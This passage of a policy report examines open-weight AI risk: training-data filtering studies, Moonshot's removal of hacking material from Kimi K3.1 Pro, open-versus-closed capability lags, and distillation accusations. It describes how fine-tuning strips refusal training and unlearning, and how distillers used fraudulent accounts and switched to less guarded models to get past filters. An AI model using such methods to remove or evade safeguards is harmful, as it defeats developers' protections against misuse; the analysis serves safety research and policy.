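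OpenAI used o3 for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below High. An open model that beat o3 could still pass if it was also below High, so OpenAI's reasoning doesn't strictly require open models to stay behind closed ones. But the effect Brooks describes becomes hard to avoid once the best closed models reach High. A company can protect a High model with filters and monitoring if it offers the model through its own service, but not if it releases the weights. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had outscored every expert on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Under OpenAI's rule, an open-weight model could match the best closed models only if developers found safeguards that survive retraining, or if society became able to withstand what such a model can do.

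Brooks would also accept a requirement that frontier developers obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. Özcan and colleagues want similar scrutiny. They disagree mainly about what to do when the tests leave the danger uncertain. Brooks would let the developer publish, while Özcan and colleagues would require stricter conditions as models become more capable.

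## Removing dangerous material from the training data

OpenAI left some dangerous documents out of gpt-oss's training data. Whether this matters depends on what an attacker needs, which may be any capable model or only particular knowledge that the model picked up in training. If that knowledge is hard to get elsewhere, a developer could publish weights that lack it, and everyone else would still get a useful model.

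### Ignorance and refusal

Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leaves them intact. A little more fine-tuning removes the wrapper. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which alters a finished model to erase particular knowledge, but an attacker can usually undo this within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

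If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data instead, the model never learns it. Filtering is also the most direct ablation of a model, because the developer can compare the filtered model with one trained in the same way on the full data. Deleting weights from a finished model cannot replace this experiment, because a network does not store its knowledge of virology in one separable place.

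### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, who mostly worked at the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), trained several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 500 billion tokens of general text, followed by 50 billion tokens of selected, more instructive text. The filter worked as follows:

1. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats.
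2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the general documents passed.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and rejected those it judged dangerous.

The classifier added less than 1% to the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which came to 8.4% of the general documents and 9.4% of the selected ones. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text twice to keep the number of training tokens the same for all models. Much of the discarded text must have been harmless biology, so the experiment measured the effect of removing a broad area of knowledge and not just the dangerous part.

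The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts that tend to go with dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when random guessing should score 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

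The strictly filtered models did no better than chance on that second version, and they did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Their scores on common sense, reading and general knowledge did not appear to drop.

### What the filtered models withstood

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the scientific text that the filter was designed to exclude. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models protected by circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text.

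| Attack | Filtered model | Unfiltered model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the excluded science | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Much less resistance |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text | No change | Protection quickly disappeared |
| Sixteen worked examples in the prompt | Some protection | Better protection |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | No protection | Good protection |
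| Fine-tuning plus a passage containing the answer | No protection | No protection |

Combining the two methods gave better protection than either alone, but it also failed against the last attack.

Ten thousand steps is far more than earlier safeguards withstood, but still very little compared with training a model. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, and used less than 0.1% as much text as the models' original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and a collection of truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise, though nobody knows how good that collection would have to be.

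Filtered models can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but this weakness has a similar limit. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. An attacker could therefore attach a search tool to a filtered model, but the researchers point out that a person who can search for the information can also read it without a model. Consistent with this, the 2026 study of novices doing biology tasks on a computer found that models gave no advantage in a task where every participant already had the key paper. A novice who cannot understand the paper might still need a model to explain it, and a filtered model might be able to do so.

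The team also tried teaching models false biology, expecting this to protect them better than leaving them ignorant. It did not, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

### Filtering at different scales

A safeguard that works on a small model may fail on a large one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights to see how the effect of filtering changes with size. Models this small cannot do anything dangerous, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge as a stand-in, while keeping knowledge of biology.

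Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, and models can learn from fragments. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English pages, for example, but the model picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. They replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model was neither shown the token nor trained to predict it, and kept the rest of the document.

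The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When the researchers removed whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both setbacks grew with scale because loss on medical text fell more slowly with compute when the data was filtered, the same kind of difference in slope that separated the transformer from older networks. Suppose this loss falls in proportion to C⁻ᵇ without filtering and to C⁻ᶠ with it, where C is the compute and f is smaller than b. The factor by which filtering reduces the effective compute then grows in proportion to C^(1 − f/b). If f were half of b, a hundredfold increase in compute would make this factor ten times larger.

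The filtered model scored at about chance level on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Its answers to common health questions were about ten times less correct. It was also ten times more resistant to fine-tuning than a model treated with a leading unlearning method. It learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although some researchers had worried that a model would need training data on a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

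These results support those of *Deep Ignorance*, using a different subject and a finer filter. They don't show that the trend continues up to frontier models, which have hundreds or thousands of times as many weights. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that larger models learn more from each example and so need a more thorough filter. Rathi and Radford found a partial remedy, since even a poor classifier worked well if they set it to remove more text and trained for long enough. However, this setting also removes more harmless text.

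Filtering at full scale is also difficult in practice, because the same facts appear in many languages and whether a passage is harmful depends on its context. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments with training data as expensive and error-prone. *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that a government could use the same methods to keep a model from learning anything the government wanted to suppress. Censorship can also affect more than one developer's models. Western models censor their answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

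### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried data removal on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model near the frontier. The model had become much better at hacking than Moonshot wanted a published model to be. The company told reporters it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

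According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot's announcement disclosed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws had risen steadily as the company scaled up post-training. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the mid-training data, which is the selected text a model is trained on after general pre-training, and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

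It then compared the resulting model with one trained with the material left in, using an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose, with the software's usual protections switched on. It had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
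|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro without the removal had scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the removal eliminated only 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the material Moonshot removed. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 also scored low on hacking in an official evaluation, at 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

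Later evidence from outside the company suggests that the released model is still good at hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well on three new simulated networks as the closed model Anthropic had released in June. Neither model could complete the hardest network.

The model's general abilities remained high. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. Moonshot published only the hacking results from its comparison of the model with and without the removed material, so a small loss of ordinary programming ability could have gone unnoticed.

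Moonshot judged K3.1 Pro relative to other models, saying it remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also said open weights would help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review. The scores also suggest that removing the material denied attackers little. K3.1 Pro went from scoring above V4.1-Flash to scoring below it, so anyone who wanted the model that was better at hacking could use V4.1-Flash, which is DeepSeek's.

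### Why facts may be easier to remove than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, because a model can learn it only from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with tendencies such as writing abusive text, which need no special knowledge. They examined models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and found that the filtering did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

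Hacking requires both specific knowledge and general skill. Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning the name of a known technique, but finding a flaw mostly means reading code closely, working out what it does with unexpected input, and trying again when an attempt fails. Good programmers need the same skills, so Moonshot could not remove them without ruining the model for its customers. This fits the results of OpenAI's hacking tests, in which general faults such as giving up early held gpt-oss back.

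Programs also give quick feedback. A model can run an exploit, read the error and fix the code within seconds, which lets it rediscover a method that nobody taught it. It cannot check a laboratory procedure that way. This would make missing facts harder to replace in biology than in computing, at least until models can direct experiments themselves.

The contrast between the two cases is weaker evidence for this explanation than it appears, because the experiments differed in more than their subject. O'Brien and colleagues filtered all of their models' training data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so it kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The tests also differed. The biology questions mostly tested recall, while Moonshot's test supplied the source code and a hint in the prompt, where filtering the training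 data cannot remove them. A model trained from the start without any security material might lose far more than 9.5 points. A filtered biology model might appear more capable if it were tested on solving problems with the relevant papers provided.

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless. Moonshot's result suggests that this can happen in programming, though its filter may also have missed some of the security material.

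### Viral data left out of biological models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, an open-weight model, learned to predict DNA by training on genomes from all domains of life. Its developers kept viruses that infect bacteria but deliberately left out those that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants.

Excluding the data only partly worked. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) compared a version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights before and after fine-tuning on the kind of data its developers had left out. In some cases the missing ability returned quickly. Even before fine-tuning, the model's internal activity contained some relevant information, presumably because viruses share patterns with the organisms it was trained on. Black and colleagues also found that fine-tuning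 Evo 2 partly restored what the exclusion had removed. Neither result means that the model could design a working virus, which is much harder than predicting a sequence.

A partial failure is less surprising for a sequence model than it would be for a language model. O'Brien and colleagues had hoped that an attacker would struggle to assemble good training text. A sequence model trains on the sequences themselves, without written explanations, and scientists have put many of these sequences in public databases. The excluded data were therefore not scarce, even though the model needed them to gain the ability.

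Excluding dangerous sequences from the training data still prevents one kind of leak, because a model cannot repeat a sequence from memory if it was not trained on it. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines how outsiders can make Evo 2 reproduce sequences from its training data by giving it the start of each one.

Developers also have to decide how much to leave out. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tests this choice on protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. The broadest filter removes all viral proteins and their homologues (similar proteins with shared ancestry), while the narrowest removes only proteins from viruses that infect people. A narrow filter keeps the model more useful to biologists, but it leaves in close relatives of the removed proteins, from which the model may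 infer what was removed.

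## Kimi K3: how quickly closed models' abilities reach open weights

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. K3 is the predecessor of the model whose hacking ability Moonshot later tried to reduce. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and below only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI had not released their weights, yet within weeks anyone with enough hardware could run a model close to their best public ones. Estimates of how much time the two companies gained by withholding weights vary with the measure used, and how long such a delay can last depends on how Moonshot caught up.

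### How to calculate a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days an open-weight model lags behind closed models. It counts from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat the open model's score on an index of general ability to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
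| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend, since Meta's 2024 model was closer to the frontier than K3 was two years later. Each figure is also the lag at its shortest, because the lag keeps growing until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days by 3 December.

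Raschka counts back from an open model to the closed model it matched, but counting forward from a closed model can give a different lag. His dates imply that Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. K3 did not match it in July, but K3.1 Pro passed it on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Withholding Fable 5's weights therefore kept open models from reaching that level of general ability for up to five months. The 64-day figure is the wait for Fable 5.1, a later model that K3.1 Pro also matched. Both figures leave out models that companies use only internally, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

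The estimated gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the dates. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the US frontier on its combined measure of ability. Britain's AISI put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. After K3 appeared, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month gap, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce put the new gap at a couple of weeks. Raschka's method gives 95 days for K3.

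### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI judged that 18 of them suited a technical person with little security experience, 8 required more than ten years of security experience, and the other 44 fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

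| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model on the short tasks | Comparable closed model on the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.AI | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI gives the network result less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. A model that gets stuck halfway through a network may lack a particular hacking skill or be unable to keep a long plan going, and the number of steps it completed isn't enough to tell which.

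The open models were cheaper as well. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Claude run, though this helps only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. Open models aren't always this much cheaper than closed ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its general index, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04.

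The true lag may be shorter than AISI measured. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. An attacker could make that effort and also fine-tune the weights.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much more a closed model can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks frontier models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a closed model that is 4 to 7 months ahead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Two closed models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. If the doubling time had fallen to three months, for example, the same lag would mean tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long, so the difference in ability can grow even while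 the lag shrinks.

### What Kimi K3 could do

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 together before its weights came out. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline.

They used The Last Ones and a public test called ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage, from crashing the program to controlling its memory and finally to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose and take over the target.

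| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few runs, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

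The testers had switched off the American models' external filters. This is the right comparison for a decision about weights, because someone who obtained a closed model's weights could also run it without the filters. But K3 would be less far behind the filtered versions that customers can use. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The assessment was quick. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only a few tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network also has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a way through.

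The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own systems and found it closer to the frontier. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models first did so in early 2026. K3 made progress on a harder set that involves research on real targets, but solved none of those challenges. K3's first success thus came only months after that of closed models, though it was much further behind them in reliability.

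### If Moonshot had kept K3 closed

Moonshot's decision about K3 gives a second way to estimate how long withholding a model's weights delays public access to its abilities. The open model already available in July, GLM-5.2, was weaker than K3. By late October, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had far outscored K3 on Moonshot's in-house hacking test. On 1 December, Amazon published Ergo, which had a higher general score than K3. If Moonshot had never released K3 or K3.1 Pro, people would have waited about three months for an open model better than K3 at hacking and about four months for one better overall.

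These estimates assume that DeepSeek and Amazon would have made the same progress without K3. Moonshot published a technical report and some of its software along with the weights, and if rivals learned from them, withholding everything would have caused a longer delay than estimated. But the scores come from only two tests, and an earlier open model may already have been good enough for a particular attacker.

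### What defenders can do with the time

AISI says the lag gives defenders who can use the best closed models a chance to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes their warning to mean that nobody can restrict these abilities to well-meaning people any longer, and he agrees.

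The preparation time for Claude Mythos 5's abilities was about five months, from the model's release in June to the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights in November. AISI found the two models comparable and concluded that the gap had broadly held since its July estimate, while the hacking ability anyone could download had risen.

The three simulated networks it used for this comparison were better protected than The Last Ones. On one of them, Doing Life, the machines had up-to-date software and antivirus protection, yet K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The two results are too close to rank the models. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) puts the cost of each K3.1 Pro success at about $42. An organisation that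 took only basic precautions during those five months could still have been vulnerable.

The time also helps defenders less if they cannot use the closed model. Anthropic does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, so a small company without access has to rely on others to find flaws in the software it uses. Open weights may help such a company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models to defend itself against the attack by OpenAI's models in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

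### How Moonshot could have caught up

Moonshot did not have the weights of Claude or GPT, so it must have got K3's abilities some other way, partly through its own research. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a method called Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in three of every four attention layers. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows quickly with the length of the text. Moonshot's method keeps a memory of fixed size and controls when to overwrite old information separately for each value in it. In Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025, the method cut memory use by up to 75%. Moonshot said that this and other changes to the design and data made training K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as training its predecessor.

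Moonshot could build on methods that other laboratories had published, and they can now build on Moonshot's. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes the release of K3's technical report, fast attention code and tools for running agents. Withholding weights does not slow this exchange of methods.

A model of K3's size also takes a great deal of compute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot got around American export controls by using servers in Thailand with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips (Park, 2026, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*). The US Commerce Department was investigating whether Chinese firms had access to such chips (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). If Moonshot had access,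 export controls failed to keep a scarce ingredient from it.

### The accusations of distillation

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of copying Claude's abilities by training on its answers. On 22 July he wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable for the development of its K3 model" (quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a broader accusation he made in an April memo, where he warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

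China rejected the July accusation and insisted that its AI industry had made its own progress, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). Park noted that Moonshot had not responded four days before the weights were due. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some cited K3's technical innovations.

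OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each reported in February 2026 that others had tried to copy their models by distillation, though these reports were not about Fable and K3. Google described one attempt that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It attributed 3.4 million of them to Moonshot, which had concentrated on programming, data analysis, computer vision and the use of tools and computers.

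In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported larger numbers, attributing over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot and over 151 million to Alibaba. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and saving some of the answers for training. The same month, three American security agencies named Moonshot and five other Chinese companies in an advisory that called distillation the core of how they build models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies replied to requests for comment.

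Anthropic can judge the size of these campaigns well because it can count the requests that reach its servers. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and it cannot observe how much the answers improved their models. Its September report also doesn't support the part of Kratsios's claim about Fable. The report describes Moonshot's campaign as aimed at the Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it mentions came from Z.AI. Moonshot released K3 just over five weeks after Fable 5 came out, which would have left little time to train on Fable 5's answers. The government may have had other information, but it had published none when Shen's article appeared.

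The quantity of data was large enough to matter. In early 2025, DeepSeek had greatly improved smaller models' mathematics with about 800,000 examples prepared from R1, and Anthropic counted almost 30 times as many exchanges with Moonshot in three months. But an exchange is not necessarily a useful training example, and K3 was already much stronger than those smaller models. Only Moonshot could run the ablation needed to measure what distillation contributed, which would mean training K3 again without Claude's answers.

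### Whether blocked answers held K3 back

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why K3 was close to the frontier in general but far behind in hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little about exploiting flaws, and a model trained on them would learn only the programming. The joint British and American assessment is consistent with this hypothesis but did not test it.

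Other causes could have produced K3's weak hacking score even if Moonshot had never used Claude's answers. The Decoder later reported that K3 also lagged in mathematics, and filters against hacking would not have blocked mathematical answers. Irregular thought K3 lacked reliability over long attacks more than it lacked knowledge of security. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular tests in a way that harmed its performance elsewhere, though Clark works for Anthropic, one of Moonshot's competitors.

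Z.AI's behaviour is better evidence that filters can hinder distillation. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the company tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems. Anthropic reports that its safeguards degraded the attempt until Z.AI gave up, and that Z.AI's employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. A filter on one model may therefore do little to prevent distillation if another capable model answers the same questions.

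K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, is a tougher test of the hypothesis. If Moonshot had needed closed models' hacking answers, K3.1 Pro should have stayed weak unless the company found a new supply. Instead, about three months after K3, it scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's in-house test, even though Moonshot had removed security material from its training. It also matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil either of its Mythos models. Maier reports that Moonshot kept K3's base and gave the new model much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

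The most likely explanation is that general training in programming and long tasks gave K3 most of what it had lacked. If so, K3 did not need closed models' hacking answers, although it might have improved sooner with them. This evidence is not conclusive, because Moonshot's in-house test measures something different from ExploitBench. Moonshot could also have collected hacking answers from a less guarded model before October, and Anthropic's count of Moonshot's exchanges stops in July.

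The subject of the answers may matter less than the hypothesis assumes. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. Anthropic published no figures for this, but it is consistent with K3.1 Pro's improvement. If Anthropic is right, blocking dangerous answers stops a closed model from helping attackers directly, but its ordinary answers can still make an open model more capable.

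### Protecting answers as well as weights

A company that keeps its weights secret still sells the model's answers. If those answers help rivals catch up, they are an ingredient that securing the weights does not protect, and the rival's model gains the abilities without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, uses software to detect distillation and asks some suspicious accounts to prove their identity. The American advisory goes further and suggests that companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer could then get worse answers without knowing.

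Refusing to sell the model to the public would protect its answers more completely. If distillation from the best models keeps the lag short, open-weight developers should take longer to match a restricted model than a publicly available one. The June 2026 releases show no such difference. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 148 days after the publicly available Fable 5, and between 127 and 156 days after the restricted Mythos 5, depending on which day in June Anthropic released it. This is only one pair of models, and K3.1 Pro was compared with Fable 5 on general ability but with Mythos 5 on hacking. Moonshot may also have learned enough from Anthropic's public models not to need answers from Mythos.

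## Laws and export controls that had to name the critical ingredients

Companies can protect weights and answers only on their own servers, so some officials have turned to export controls, which restrict what people may send across a border. Cremean (2026) notes that in American law these controls cover services, technology and information as well as goods. Officials have to specify what each rule controls, so its text shows which ingredients they thought a rival lacked. The United States made such judgements about technology in general decades before it had to make them about weights.

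### The Bucy report

In the mid-1970s American officials judged exports to the Soviet bloc largely product by product. A Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, reviewed this approach in 1976. After studying airframes, jet engines, semiconductors and instruments, it concluded that the government should focus less on finished products and more on the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. A buyer who gets a complete jet engine factory, with training for its staff, can make engines for decades, while a buyer who gets a single engine may never work out how to make another.

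The task force named three things to control: design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment that a production line could not do without, and products that came with advanced instruction in how to use or maintain them. It also ranked the ways of passing technology on. Building a factory for the buyer or training its engineers transferred the most, while ordinary sales and trade exhibitions transferred much less. Officials were to refuse an export that would give the buyer a revolutionary advance, but could allow one that brought only gradual improvement. The task force wanted to preserve America's lead time, so it looked for ingredients that determined how soon a rival would catch up.

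Weights don't fit this scheme well. They resemble a finished product, because people can learn little from a finished network about how its developer trained it. On Bucy's reasoning, a government that wanted to stay ahead in AI would guard training methods first, much as Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. But people can copy weights for free and turn them into a better model in a few weeks, which an engine's owner can't do with an engine. The report was also concerned with rival states that wanted to build up an industry, whereas a criminal who wants to break into a bank's computers needs only the product.

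### A list that officials rarely used

In 1979 Congress adopted Bucy's approach and told the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. The first version, finished in 1980, was classified and about 700 pages long. Such a list would tend to grow, because an official who leaves out something important may be blamed later, while nobody is likely to notice a harmless entry.

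The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2006 that officials rarely used the list when making export decisions. They found it too broad and often out of date, and consulted their own experts instead. A second audit in 2013 also found the list outdated. The idea that know-how matters more than products may well have been right, but a licensing officer could not decide from it alone whether to approve a particular sale, and the department did not revise the entries often enough to keep them current.

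A 1982 panel of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Dale Corson, proposed a short test instead of a long list. It concerned university research, which the panel thought the government should leave alone unless the technology met all of four conditions:

1. It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
2. It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
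3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States was the only source, or any other friendly source guarded it equally well.

The fourth condition, a test of scarcity, would have exempted most technologies that a rival could get elsewhere, however useful they were. Model weights comparable to those that several Chinese companies publish would fail this test today.

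Congress tried again in 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, which ordered the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The government had to consider whether other countries were developing them, whether a control would limit their spread, and how it would affect American research. That November the Commerce Department asked for public comment on 14 broad categories. The one for AI included neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision and natural language processing, which together cover most of the field.

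The Commerce Department never produced the comprehensive list that some in Congress had expected. It added narrower controls one at a time, such as a 2020 rule on software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. In 2022 it stopped trying to classify each technology as emerging or foundational, because the distinction was delaying its work. The narrow controls were easier to apply, but each covered only a use that officials had already thought of.

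### The NTIA's advice to watch and prepare

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of powerful models whose weights anyone could download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out the study, receiving 332 public comments and holding two public events. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

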